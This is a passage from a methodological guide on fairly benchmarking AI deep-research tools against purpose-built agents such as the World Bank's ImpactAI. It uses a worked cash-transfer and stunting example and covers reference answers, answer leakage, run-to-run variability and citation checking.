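Part of the difference in dollars may come from a change in method or price base. A tool that quoted the draft correctly would still be marked wrong if the reference answer came from the summary. It is fairer to name the version in the reference answer and treat the outdated number as a separate kind of error, because the tool cited the draft accurately but missed the newer version.

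Some published findings also fail when other researchers repeat the study. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 SCORE papers. When each paper was counted once, 49.3% replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and showed the original pattern. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A report that takes its effect sizes from original studies will therefore often exaggerate them.

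The original result is still the correct answer to a question about what the original study found, but the reference answer to a question about whether the effect exists has to include the replication. The coders should record the replication's estimate and its uncertainty instead of "failed to replicate," because researchers define failure differently. Tyner and colleagues got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions.

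The highest rate came from pooling each original study with its replication, which counts the original evidence as support for itself. The reanalysis *Evaluation of replication success* also pools the two and compares the results with and without a correction for bias in the original study. If the coders want a single number for a disputed finding, a corrected estimate is safer than a plain average.

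### Checking the experts

One possible way to avoid these problems is to ask an expert to settle the answers. Huang and colleagues tested how well experts check claims in deep-research reports. They recruited PhD students in education, public health and three engineering-related fields. Each student read reports on questions from their own specialty, checked sampled sentences against the cited source and the wider literature, and labeled each sentence supported, contradicted or inconclusive. A sentence counted as contradicted if any part of it was false.

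A quarter of the sentences were hidden checks, for which Huang and colleagues already knew the answer. They made most of these by planting an error in a genuine sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The students knew that the batches contained hidden checks and that their full pay depended on passing them. They got 87 of 143 right (60.8%).

Of the 143 hidden sentences, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who marked everything as unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts' 40% error rate on these sentences therefore can't be applied to ordinary claims. The result mainly shows that experts working alone miss many errors, which is still a serious weakness in someone who supplies the correct answers.

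Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An AI agent checks the same claims and gives its verdicts and evidence. Where it disagrees with the current label, the expert compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger. They ran three rounds with increasingly capable agents:

| Stage | Expert accuracy on the hidden checks |
|---|---|
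| Experts alone | 60.8% |
| After first audit | 80.4% |
| After second audit | 85.3% |
| After third audit | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the experts corrected 32 wrong labels after seeing a correct verdict from the agent, and changed 4 correct labels to wrong ones. They corrected none of the 16 claims that both the expert and the agent had gotten wrong. The procedure can fix mistakes that people and models don't share, but it gives experts no reason to recheck the mistakes they do share. No group of experts took a second look without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

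Experts spent more than 400 hours on the whole project, which covered 944 claims from 20 reports. The three audits took about a third of the experts' time on the test portion, because the experts only had to revisit disputed claims.

The same procedure can improve a reference answer. After the two coders agree, a model that isn't competing challenges their answer, and an expert judges the evidence. A competing model could gain an advantage by shaping the answers it is scored against. DeepFact-Eval, an agent built by Huang and colleagues, made the challenges in DeepFact's last two audits and then outscored rival fact-checkers on the resulting benchmark. It may well be the best of them, but it had helped to shape the labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune a benchmark to the challenger's style, and they plan a new expert audit whenever more than 5% of the verdicts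 have changed.

### When the tool finds the answer key

If a reference answer comes from a published review, the tools can usually find that review too. A tool can copy the main result from the abstract and score as well as one that read 40 studies and weighed them. The test then measures whether the tool found one document, and a purpose-built agent could win or lose the comparison just because of whether its index contains the review. A user might still be happy with the copied result, since a good researcher also looks for an existing review first.

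Blocking the review's web address helps only a little, because the same article may be on the journal's website, in PubMed Central and in an institution's repository, and later papers quote its results. With a frozen web, where every system searches the same stored set of pages, the tester can remove all known copies. With a live product, the tester can at least search the product's report and any visible log for the review's title and exact numbers.

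A better remedy is to ask for an answer that the review doesn't contain. The tester can extend the review to a later date, adding new studies under its original rules and recalculating the average. This takes a lot of work, but a system that copies the old number may then be wrong. Another option is to get a finished review from its researchers and run every system before the review goes online.

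Models may also have memorized the answer in training. Holtdirk and colleagues checked for this by giving their model the reference to a paper and the claim, but no data, and asking for the effect size. They flagged a study if the answer came within 0.05 of the published value, and their results were largely the same after accounting for this. A tester can ask the underlying model each question with search turned off, if the product allows it. A correct answer doesn't prove memorization, since small effects are easy to guess, but the tester can report scores with and without the questions the model answered correctly this way.

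The developers of a purpose-built agent can also leak answers by tuning it on questions that later appear in the test. Holtdirk and colleagues used 10 of their 180 studies to develop their system, so they recalculated the results without those 10, and the share of matching conclusions fell from 80% to 79%. A tester comparing products should exclude such questions from the start.

The most informative design includes some questions that have an accessible review and some that don't. The first group tests how well a tool finds existing syntheses, and the second tests how well it produces its own.

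### A worked example: cash transfers and child stunting

Suppose the tester starts with "Do cash transfers reduce child stunting?" Stunting means low height for a child's age, as the Transfer Project's *Impacts of cash transfers in Africa on child nutritional status* defines it. The short question doesn't specify the countries, the ages or the date, so the tester expands it:

*Do cash transfer programs in low- and middle-income countries reduce stunting among children under five? Give the direction and approximate size of the average effect, say how certain it is, and say whether it differs between regions. Use research published by June 30, 2026.*

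The basis is a meta-analysis by Manley, Alderman and Gentilini (2022), *More evidence on cash transfers and child nutritional outcomes*. They pooled 41 estimates and found that cash transfer programs reduced stunting by 1.35% (95% confidence interval: 0.35% to 2.35%).

The two coders now read the article separately, and they may well reach different answers because the abstract gives 1.35% and the discussion gives 2.1%. A table comparing the article with the team's 2020 review shows that the earlier review had 27 estimates and an average of 2.11%, so the discussion probably repeats the old figure.

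The main results table contains another error. It gives the interval as −2.34 to 0.35, which includes zero and would make the effect statistically insignificant. The abstract gives the upper end as −0.35, which fits both the average and the reported *p*-value of below 0.01, so the table is almost certainly missing a minus sign. A coder who read only the table would have recorded the wrong conclusion.

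The coders also have to decide whether "1.35%" means a drop of 1.35 percentage points or 1.35 percent. If 40% of children are stunted, the first would leave 38.65% stunted and the second 39.46%. The article describes the change as "relative to baseline," which could mean either. Percentage points are more likely, because evaluations usually report changes in stunting that way. The coders should check a few of the original studies to confirm this and record what they find.

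Manley and colleagues stopped searching in March 2021, so the tester has to look for newer evidence. The search should find the meta-analysis by Crosta and colleagues, which seems to disagree. In a later version of their paper, stunting is one of three outcomes whose intervals include zero. The two teams included different programs:

| | Manley and colleagues | Crosta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
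| Study design | Any with a clear comparison group | Randomized trials only |
| Conditions on the money | Allowed (43% of studies) | Excluded, with two nominal exceptions |
| One-off payments | Excluded | Included |
| Cash combined with training or other costly help | Some included | Excluded |
| Result for stunting | Reduction; interval excludes zero | Interval includes zero |

The rules for Crosta and colleagues come from their March 2024 draft. Their result does not rule out an effect of cash on stunting, and both teams also found that cash increased children's height for their age. The results are compatible with a small average benefit that is less certain for unconditional cash alone.

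The coders can now write the reference answer, which is that cash transfers probably reduce stunting slightly, by about one to two percentage points on average. The estimates vary widely between programs, from a drop of 10 points to a rise of 11 in the studies that Manley and colleagues collected, and the evidence for unconditional cash alone doesn't rule out zero effect. Graders will accept any average reduction from 1 to 2.2 points, which covers the estimates from both reviews by Manley's team and allows for rounding.

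By region, Manley and colleagues estimated reductions of 2.72 points in Latin America, 2.01 in South Asia, 0.84 in East Asia and 0.65 in sub-Saharan Africa. Only the South Asian estimate was significant at the 5% level. This difference in significance doesn't establish that the regions differ, and the article reports no direct test of South Asia against Africa. A good report can say that the estimate was larger in South Asia than in sub-Saharan Africa, but it shouldn't say that cash works in South Asia and fails in Africa.

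Before running the tools, the coders should try the marking rules on some likely answers:

| Statement in a report | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programs reduce stunting by about 1.4 percentage points | Correct | Matches the pooled estimate |
| Programs reduce stunting by 2.1 percentage points | Accepted | The 2020 estimate, still inside the range |
| Programs reduce stunting by 1.31 percentage points | Wrong | This is the estimate for wasting, or low weight for height |
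| Crosta and colleagues showed that cash has no effect on stunting | Wrong | Their interval includes zero, which is a weaker finding |
| Cash reduces stunting in South Asia but not in Africa | Overstated | No direct test of the difference |

The third statement shows why graders have to check that a number refers to the right outcome as well as that it falls inside the range. A similar mix-up could happen with *Effectiveness of cash-plus programmes on early childhood outcomes* (Little, Roelen and colleagues, 2021), which compared cash combined with other help against cash alone. Its estimates measure how much the other help adds, so a report can't use them as the effect of cash.

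The last step is to test the question for leakage. The abstract by Manley and colleagues gives the average effect, so a tool can answer the main part without reading further. The tester can add a question about age, for which the article has separate estimates. The reduction in stunting was 1.65 points for children under two and 1.64 for those aged two to five, so the reference answer is that the estimates were practically the same. The discussion mentions only that the effect on average height seemed larger in older children. A tool that skims the discussion could wrongly report that the effect on stunting was also larger in that group.

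## Setting up a fair comparison with a purpose-built agent

Once the questions and reference answers are ready, the tester has to decide which systems to run and under what conditions. Differences in the language model, the sources, the search steps or the money spent per question could each affect the scores, so the tester needs to know how the purpose-built agent works before planning the comparison.

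### ImpactAI

ImpactAI is a research assistant for people who plan or study development programs. The World Bank announced its launch in October 2025 (World Bank, 2025) and now advertises answers based on more than 15,000 randomized trials. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, written before the launch, ImpactAI covers only English-language studies in development economics.

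Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. *Extracting Experimental Evidence at Scale* (2026), by a World Bank team, explains how language models turn each paper into database records. The system first discards tables that don't report the trial's main effects. It then identifies the groups in the trial, the outcomes, and the best estimate for each outcome. In the team's example, a 35-page paper on cash transfers and farm training in Kenya, the system keeps 3 of the 12 tables. Comparing three treatment groups with the control group on eight outcomes gives 24 estimates.

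Trials report effects in different units, such as kilograms per hectare or percentage points. The system converts them to Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the treatment and control group means in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. In the example, cash plus training raised crop production by 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval: 0.13 to 0.49). A separate language model then rereads the paper and scores how consistent each estimate is with it. Estimates with low scores go to a person.

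The World Bank team also had seven annotators with economics degrees extract results by hand, and describes the system's precision as close to theirs. Precision covers only the estimates the system extracted, not the ones it missed. The team says the system's weak spots include very long tables and trials with many treatment groups. It also finds it reassuring that the database's average effect of 0.07 standard deviations resembles the averages in other collections, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

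Wang (2026), in *ImpactAI*, describes five stages that follow when a user asks a question, such as what the evidence shows on cash transfers and women's empowerment in South Asia:

1. The system parses the question into labels for the program, the outcome and the region.
2. It retrieves papers by both meaning and exact wording, then filters and ranks them using the labels.
3. It standardizes the effects and calculates a random-effects average.
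4. A language model writes an answer using only the retrieved papers, or reports that the evidence is insufficient.
5. The system adds citations that link each claim to the record of its study.

A random-effects average assumes that the true effect differs from program to program. Let *gᵢ* be the effect found in trial *i*, *vᵢ* its sampling variance, and *τ²* the estimated variance of the true effects between programs. Then:

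average = Σ*wᵢgᵢ* ÷ Σ*wᵢ*, where *wᵢ* = 1 ÷ (*vᵢ* + *τ²*)

Suppose a large trial found an effect of 0.30 with a variance of 0.0025, and a small trial found 0.10 with a variance of 0.01. If the true effects didn't differ, *τ²* would be zero, the large trial would get four times the weight of the small one, and the weighted average would be 0.26. If *τ²* is 0.01, the large trial gets only 1.6 times the weight and the average drops to 0.22. A general tool that reads the same two papers has no fixed rule for combining their results, although it could write code to do so.

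The calculation can't correct mistakes from earlier stages. If the system gives a question the wrong outcome label, it may leave out half the relevant trials and still produce a precise-looking average.

ImpactAI's units can also lead to grading errors. The reference answer on child stunting in the previous section was a drop of 1 to 2.2 percentage points. If 40% of children are stunted, a common formula based on odds ratios converts a drop of 1.35 percentage points to about 0.03 standard deviations. A grader who compares "0.03" with "1 to 2.2" could mark a correct answer wrong.

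Limiting the model to retrieved papers should prevent nearly all invented references, but the model can still misstate the papers' findings. 3ie, an organization that supports impact evaluations, runs a similar chatbot, DevChat, on a human-curated database. It warns that a chatbot may overestimate a program's effectiveness by relying on a single study and ignoring its context. The World Bank says in its FAQ that ImpactAI "guarantees accuracy," but its *Terms and Conditions* (2026) give no guarantee that the tool will be free of errors. Wang lists what the Bank evaluates, including recall and effect sizes, but reports no scores.

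### Policy Atlas and agents that economists build themselves

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, built Policy Atlas to cover a wider range of evidence, including policy reports and expert opinion. According to Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool*, the team first had a language model rate each document out of five stars. The ratings were inconsistent, and users couldn't tell how the model had arrived at them.

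Nesta replaced the ratings with fixed rules. GPT-5.2 assigns each document to a category based on its title and abstract. Each category has a base score, from one star for expert opinion to five for systematic reviews and meta-analyses. Randomized trials and quasi-experimental studies get the same base score. Another rule lowers the scores of causal studies with small samples.

Policy Atlas also groups documents about similar policies into themes. A theme gets the highest score among its documents, but the rules cap this score if the samples are small, there is only one study, or the evidence is thin.

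The rules make a score easier to understand and dispute, but they mostly rate the type of study, so a badly run trial starts with as many stars as a good one. The model can also put a study in the wrong category. The best combination of model and prompt agreed with human labels on 69 of 90 documents (76.7%), and that figure may be slightly too high because Nesta used the same 90 documents to choose the best of six combinations. In a comparison with deep-research tools, graders should check Policy Atlas's stars separately from its summaries, since either could be right without the other.

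Economists can also build their own agent. *AI Agents for Economic Research* (Korinek, 2025) starts with a small program that answers questions from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's economic database. A language model chooses a data series, the program downloads it, and the model writes an answer with the latest number.

Korinek then builds a deep-research agent in about 300 lines of code, most of which an AI coding agent wrote from his instructions. A lead model splits the question into subtasks, and a commercial search service finds pages for each one. The program can run more searches before cheaper models analyze the results in parallel. A final step combines their analyses into a report.

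Korinek's sample report, on how advanced AI might affect the labor market, cost about one cent in model use plus 15 searches. He cites estimates that a commercial report costs around a dollar in computing, and calls his agent's analysis "clearly less sophisticated." The part he printed cites the Brookings Institution and Veritone, a company that sells AI software, but no economics journal.

An agent like Korinek's is useful for experiments because the tester can change every part of it, but it would be a poor benchmark for a new purpose-built agent. It ran on GPT-4.1, so beating it in December 2026 might only show that language models have improved.

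### Two comparisons that answer different questions

A tester can compare the systems as users get them or under controlled conditions. A ministry choosing a research tool needs to compare the products as sold, with whatever model, sources and limits come with each. Someone deciding whether to build an agent needs a controlled comparison, which gives every system the same model, sources and budget so that only the design differs.

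| | As sold | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which system should a user choose? | Does the agent's design help? |
| Model | Whatever each product uses | The same for all |
| Sources | Each system's own | The same stored set |
| Budget | Each product's normal limits | The same cap for all |
| What a win can't tell you | Why the system won | Whether it would beat a finished product |

The two comparisons can have different winners. ImpactAI might give better answers than ChatGPT on cash transfers because of its trial database, even if its workflow adds nothing. A well-designed agent might also win the controlled test but lose to a commercial product that has a stronger model and access to more of the web.

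Outsiders can't run every system in a controlled test because they can't replace ImpactAI's database or ChatGPT's search engine. They can build their own agent with ChatGPT's language model, but that would test their agent and not OpenAI's product. A controlled test of ImpactAI would need the World Bank's cooperation.

Even the as-sold test has practical limits. The World Bank's terms for ImpactAI, last updated in February 2026, allow access only through the website, forbid scraping, and give 20 queries a day and 200 a month as example limits. At 20 queries a day, running 50 questions three times each would take eight days. The terms also forbid public statements about the beta version's performance without the Bank's written approval. ImpactAI has since opened to outside users, but anyone planning to publish results should ask permission before starting.

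An equal budget is harder to define than an equal model. If the tester caps the number of searches, an agent that makes many small searches will run out before one that makes a few large ones. A cap on total cost is usually fairer. *AstaBench* (2025), a test suite for scientific research agents, accounts for computing cost in its scoring.

The right cap also depends on the agent. *DR Tulu* (2025) tested its deep-research models with caps of 1 to 15 tool calls and found that performance usually stopped improving at about five, though one version sometimes benefited from up to ten. A cap of three would have lowered that version's score because of a limit that users might never face. Running a few questions at two or three different caps first will show whether the ranking depends on the cap.

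### Swapping one part at a time

If the purpose-built agent wins, the tester can find out which part made the difference by changing one part at a time and keeping everything else fixed. For ImpactAI, the obvious experiment is to give a general agent the same trial database, and then to run ImpactAI's workflow on the open web.

Suppose these are the scores out of 100, with the same language model throughout:

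| | General workflow | Purpose-built workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | 50 | 55 |
| Trial database | 62 | 75 |

The purpose-built agent beats the general one by 25 points. Changing only the database adds 12 points, and changing only the workflow adds 5. The remaining 8 points appear only when both are changed, perhaps because the workflow calculates averages that need the database's standardized effects. A tester who tried only one of the changes would misjudge how much each part contributes, so it is worth testing all four combinations of database and workflow.

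*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested a small language model running on a laptop. Chaganti wrote a research question from the title and abstract of each of 63 papers on machine learning and language technology from 2025. The correct sources for each question were the papers that the original paper cited. The model wrote its reports from a fixed collection of 1,062 documents that included every correct source, so any source missing from a report had been available to the model.

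Chaganti changed two things. The model received either the correct papers or whatever the search had found, and it saw between 400 and 1,500 characters of each. These are the results at the two extremes:

| Sources | Characters shown | Citation accuracy | Recall of the correct papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search | 400 | 45% | 40% |
| Found by search | 1,500 | 58% | 40% |
| Correct papers supplied | 400 | 37% | 63% |
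| Correct papers supplied | 1,500 | 58% | 60% |

Showing more of each paper raised citation accuracy but not recall. Supplying the correct papers raised recall by about 20 points but did not improve citation accuracy. Chaganti could not have separated these effects by comparing only the scores of two finished agents, one with long extracts and one with better sources.

The low recall came almost entirely from the search, which found 43% of the correct papers. The writing model cited about 92% of those, so recall in the finished report was 40%. A better writing model could hardly have raised this agent's recall, because most of the correct papers never reached it.

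Chaganti's numbers come from one small model and one run per setting, and a commercial tool would probably score higher. Longer extracts also went deeper into each paper, so the improvement may have come from reading beyond the abstract rather than from the extra length itself. The method should still work for social science if the tester has a stored collection containing all the studies in the reference answer.

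A tester also has to compare the effect of a swap with the difference between two runs of an unchanged system. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) does this for agents that try to reproduce published social-science results. The researchers changed only the instructions for extracting a paper's methods and reran the system on ten papers. The average grade fell by about a third of a grade step, but repeated runs of the original system differed by as much, so ten papers were too few to tell whether the new instructions were worse.

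### Baselines that are hard to beat

A win for the purpose-built agent means little if the competition was weak. The comparison should at least include ordinary chat with web search and a general coding agent, both with current models. Many people would otherwise use ordinary chat, which is faster and cheaper than deep research. If it does equally well on questions about single studies, a specialized agent isn't worth building for those questions.

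A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex can plan, search, save notes and run calculations. That covers most of what a research agent does, without any special design for economics or sociology. AstaBench compares 57 agents, some built for a single scientific task and others general enough to attempt every task in the benchmark.

The tester should give the coding agent the same language model as the purpose-built agent and, in the controlled test, the same sources. The coding agent also needs sensible instructions. If the builders spent three months improving their own prompts, it is reasonable to expect at least an afternoon's work on the baseline's.

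Running the language model with search turned off is also worthwhile. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, did this with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, it scored 89.0% without search and 91.3% with it, so someone who saw only the second score might credit search for what the model already knew. On the harder MedXpertQA, search raised the score from 28.5% to 40.6%.

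### How a builder's own agent gets an unfair advantage

Developers of a purpose-built agent often run the comparison themselves, and they can favor their own system without intending to. For example, they might tune it on the test questions. An outsider can prevent this by withholding the final test questions until the developers have stopped changing the agent.

Builders can also choose questions that their database covers. Cash transfers suit ImpactAI because economists have run many trials of them. A question on whether minimum wages reduce employment in the United States would suit it badly, since the evidence comes mainly from non-randomized studies of a rich country. A test with only questions like those on cash transfers would exaggerate how useful ImpactAI is to someone who asks both kinds.

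To avoid this, the tester can take questions from an outside list, such as past requests from government officials, and only then check whether the database covers them. The tester should report scores for covered and uncovered questions separately. ImpactAI may respond to an uncovered question by saying that it has too little evidence. This is better than a wrong answer but still leaves the user without one, so the results should count such replies as a separate category.

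The grading can also favor the builder's output format. Wang lists effect-size standardization among the things the World Bank evaluates in ImpactAI, which makes sense for checking the tool's own calculations. But in a comparison, a commercial tool that correctly reports a six-point rise in school attendance would fail a test that required Hedges' *g*. Graders should accept any unit they can convert, and if the answer must contain an average effect or a list of studies, the prompt should ask every system for it.

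The purpose-built agent can also gain an advantage from unequal treatment during the test. Its builders tend to fix and restart it when it crashes, but they may leave a rival's failed run as it is. They may also let their agent search several times and merge the results while each rival gets one attempt. The same rules for retries and total cost have to apply to every system.

### Running the systems

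Every system should get the same prompt, word for word, in a new conversation with memory and personal settings turned off. Some products will respond with clarifying questions. The tester can answer them all with one reply written in advance, for example that the question is complete and the system should use its own judgment. An improvised reply could give one system hints that the others don't get.

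An identical prompt may still suit some systems better than others. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) tried four AI tools with plain-language requests and with Boolean queries, which combine search terms with words such as AND and OR. Kudelka compared up to 20 results per run with the results of a librarian's search. Plain-language requests often returned too few papers, faulty references, and little that the librarian had found. With Boolean queries, the tools completed more runs and returned more traceable references.

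The main test should use plain-language prompts, because most users write that way. If a product's makers recommend another style, the tester can add a second set of runs, spending the same amount of time adapting the prompt to each system. Those scores should stay separate, because they show what an expert user could achieve.

The tester should log the date, time, plan, model and settings for every run. Pykälä and Kaski (2026) set a good example in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*. They tested Google's Deep Research agent and reported the exact version (deep-research-preview-04-2026), how they accessed it and the date, April 27, 2026. The agent's citations were redirect links, so they followed each one and stored the final address. A tester who saves only the report could later find that such links no longer work.

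A test of the tools as sold should use the app if the intended users do, because the programming interface may run an older model and skip the clarifying questions. Using the app takes more work, since someone has to paste in each question and save each report. The programming interface makes it easier to keep the version fixed and repeat runs, which matters more in a controlled test. Testers should state in the published results which one they used.

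The DR Tulu paper reports that search engines returned noticeably different results for the same query even within a short interval, and that the results differed more after a week. All systems should therefore answer a given question on the same day, in random order. If ImpactAI's daily limit spreads its runs over eight days, the other systems should follow the same schedule.

Before the first run, the tester should set a time limit and decide how to count failures. Timeouts, crashes and empty reports should count as wrong answers, because a user would have nothing to read. Suppose one agent finishes 40 of 50 questions and gets 36 right, while another finishes all 50 and gets 40 right. Ignoring the unfinished questions gives the first agent 90% and the second 80%. Counting them as wrong lowers the first agent's score to 72%, below the second's. If the tester's own internet connection fails,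 the tester should rerun that question for every system.

### How much repeated runs differ

Each question needs more than one run, because deep-research tools give different reports for the same prompt. Romanov and Niederer (2025), in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, ran one prompt three times in each of the deep-research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The prompt asked for research articles about splitting problems into smaller steps for language models, with a section on the life sciences. Pykälä and Kaski ran one cybersecurity prompt ten times on Google's agent.

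Both pairs of researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sources that two reports share by the number of distinct sources across both. If two reports cite 20 papers each and share 10, the index is 10 ÷ 30, or 33%, even though half of each list is the same. The last column below shows the shared portion of each list, which is more intuitive, assuming the lists are of equal length.

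| Test | System | Runs | Jaccard index | Share of each list in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanov and Niederer | ChatGPT | 3 | 31% | 47% |
| Romanov and Niederer | Claude | 3 | 23% | 37% |
| Romanov and Niederer | Gemini | 3 | 9% | 17% |
| Pykälä and Kaski | Google's agent | 10 | just over 1% | about 2% |

Romanov and Niederer write that roughly 70% of references changed between any two ChatGPT runs, but they treat the Jaccard index as the share of each list that also appears in the other. The real figure is closer to half, which is still a lot for a tool that people use to review literature. Across all nine runs, the three products cited 157 different papers, and only 3 of those papers appeared in every run.

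The 1% for Google's agent probably exaggerates the instability, because Pykälä and Kaski compared web addresses, so the same article on two websites counted as two sources. They also compared the names of organizations, products and other things in the reports, and found a median overlap of 12%. A typical report contained 162 such names, so two reports would share about 35. Names from small, well-known categories, such as countries and hacker groups, recurred most often, while names of security products rarely did.

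The same may be true of social-science literature. Repeated reports on cash transfers might all cite the few famous trials but differ in which lesser-known studies they include. If so, a recall score from a single run would be especially unreliable for the studies that are hardest to find. This is a guess, since neither test used a social-science question.

Kudelka's audit also found that better queries don't solve the problem, since results remained unstable across repeated runs even with Boolean queries. Two runs can each return 20 real, correctly described papers and still give the user different pictures of the literature, so checking references one by one won't reveal the instability.

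Reports that cite different sources can still reach the same conclusion. For example, two reports could cite separate sets of trials and agree that cash grants have little effect on work. None of these three tests measured how often the conclusion changed. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) provides some evidence from finance. Its agents analyzed the same simulated data three times and gave a yes-or-no conclusion each time. With three commercial models, all three runs agreed for 70% to 85% of the datasets. With Qwen3-32B, an open model, they agreed for 45% or less. Because the data were identical, these disagreements came from the analysis alone, whereas a deep-research tool's searches also vary.

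Averages over many questions are steadier than single reports. *TaxoBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find papers and organize them by topic, ran every model three times. Scores barely changed when the models received a fixed set of papers. They varied more when the models had to search for papers, but the strongest and weakest systems still ranked the same. A test may therefore rank products correctly even when any single report is unpredictable.

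Three runs per question are a reasonable start, though the number needed depends on how small a difference the test has to detect. The published score should be the average of all runs, because picking the best run would favor the most erratic system. The report should also state how often the conclusion changed between runs. Merging runs also changes the result. ChatGPT's three reports together cited 40 different papers, about twice as many as one report. A builder whose agent merges three searches should compare it with three merged reports from the commercial tool, or at least state the difference in cost.

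### Live or frozen web

In a live-web test, every system searches the internet as it is that day. This is the only option for most tests of tools as sold, and it includes the paywalls, broken links and poor sources that real users encounter. However, nobody can repeat the test exactly, because a new study may appear or a journal may move its pages between runs.

Systems may also find the test online. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini Deep Research answer 100 questions from MedQA, which exam-preparation websites often copy. For 60 questions, the agent opened a page that contained both the question and the answer. When Tongyi DeepResearch found a leaked answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, but the largest effect came from a set of only 149 questions, where 4% is about six answers. They also assume that questions with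 and without leaks are equally hard, which may not be true.

New social-science questions are safer than questions from famous exams because no website has copied them yet. The tester should keep them offline until the test is over. If the questions came from a published review, the tools can still find that review, so the precautions from the previous section also apply.

A frozen web removes most of these problems and allows exact reruns and swaps like Chaganti's. It is much easier to set up with an agent the tester controls. The tester can include Google's agent by turning off its web access and supplying the documents, but ImpactAI and products that work only with the live internet can't search someone else's collection.

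Building the collection takes work, and copyright can limit what goes into it. Chaganti had the full text of only 656 of the 1,062 documents, and plans to release a list and a program for rebuilding the collection instead of the articles. Many economics and sociology articles are behind paywalls, so collections in those fields could have larger gaps. A system that reads only abstracts might then look as good as one that reads whole papers, because the collection would contain little full text.

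The choice of pages also affects which system scores best. If the tester stores only the pages that the purpose-built agent found, a rival gets no credit for finding better ones. The collection should combine search results from all the systems and a librarian, and include plenty of irrelevant and low-quality pages. Finding 20 studies among 1,000 documents on the same subject is far easier than finding them on the internet, so recall on a small frozen web will usually overstate how much a system would find in practice.

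A sensible plan is to compare the tools as sold on the live web and run the controlled comparison on a frozen copy of the web. In the live test, the tester should save a copy of every cited page on the day of the run. Graders can then check each claim against the saved page, even if the original later changes or disappears.

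## Checking that references exist and support the claims

Once the reports and cited pages are saved, the tester can start checking citations. This takes less knowledge of social science than judging a report's conclusion, because each check compares a statement with a source. Published citation-accuracy scores for leading systems range from about 30% to 80%, partly because the checking rules differ.

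### From a report to labeled claims

Suppose a report on cash grants contains this sentence, with one link at the end:

*A 2021 trial of 2,000 households found that grants did not reduce adults' working hours but raised school attendance by six points, and later reviews agree.*

The tester first splits the sentence into claims that can be true or false on their own. This one has four: the size of the trial, the result for working hours, the result for attendance, and the agreement of later reviews. A language model can do the splitting. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how well research agents revise their reports, has a model return each claim with a list of the web addresses cited for it. The list can be empty, which is worth copying because it keeps uncited claims in the data.

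A large test produces too many claims to check them all by hand. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 142 statements per report from OpenAI's tool, so three runs of 50 questions would produce about 21,000. The tester should draw a random sample of statements from each report before anyone reads it.

The next step is to pair each claim with its citation. The link in the example follows the fourth claim, but most readers would assume it covers the whole sentence. The tester has to write down in advance whether a link like this covers the whole sentence, and which claims a link at the end of a paragraph covers.

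The tester opens the link or the DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to an article. A working DOI may lead to the wrong article, so the tester also checks that the author, title and year match. If they don't, the tester searches for the title in Google Scholar, a library catalog and Crossref, the main registry of DOIs for scholarly work. A title that appears in none of them is probably invented. If the article exists but the year differs, the reference is faulty, unless the tool cited the working paper version.

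The tester should also check whether the journal has retracted the article. In 2014 *Science* published a study reporting that a short conversation with a gay canvasser made voters more favorable to same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it the next year, after other researchers found signs that the survey data were fabricated. A report that cites this study as evidence is wrong even if it describes the findings accurately, though it can cite the study as an example of misconduct. Old copies online may not mention the retraction, so the tester should look up the DOI in the Retraction Watch database. A retraction counts against a tool only if it came before the tool was run.

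A comparison can include a few questions on which the best-known study has been retracted. Ordinary support checks would miss the error of citing that study, because the retracted article does contain the claim.

Finally, the tester reads the relevant part of the source and labels each claim. Suppose the link in the example leads to the article on the trial:

| Claim | What the article contains | Label |
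|---|---|---|
| The trial covered 2,000 households | The same number | Supported |
| Grants raised attendance by six points | A six-point rise among girls only | Partly supported |
| Grants did not reduce working hours | No detectable effect, but a drop of three hours is within the confidence interval | Partly supported |
| Later reviews agree | Nothing, since the reviews came later | Unsupported |

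If the tester can't get hold of the article, all four claims are uncheckable.

The fourth claim may still be true. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark that compares reports with one another, handles this by asking its model judge to decide separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether all the available evidence does. The judge may not rely on its own memory for either decision. It must also distinguish a source that contradicts the claim from one that lacks the information.

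The "partly supported" label needs the most care because it covers overstated findings. Graders can check whether the report dropped the setting in which a result holds, chose a side where the sources disagree, or merged separate findings into a conclusion that goes beyond them. These checks come from the instructions that *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) gives to research agents. Two people should label at least part of the sample independently, since the specialists Huang and colleagues tested often missed planted errors when they worked alone.

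### Paywalls and claims with several citations

A paywalled article counts as uncheckable only if the tester can't get it through a university library or find a free copy in a repository. The tester can use a working paper instead of the published article if the estimates are the same. The tester can also confirm a claim about the main result from the abstract, but can't reject a claim because the abstract omits a detail, which may be in the full text.

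Suppose 60 of 100 cited claims have full support, 20 don't and 20 are uncheckable. Leaving out the uncheckable claims gives a citation accuracy of 75%, but the true figure could be from 60% to 80%. The tester should publish all three percentages. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues left out about 15% of web addresses because their software could not read the pages, and noted that users probably couldn't read them either. That is less true of social scientists, who often have library access.

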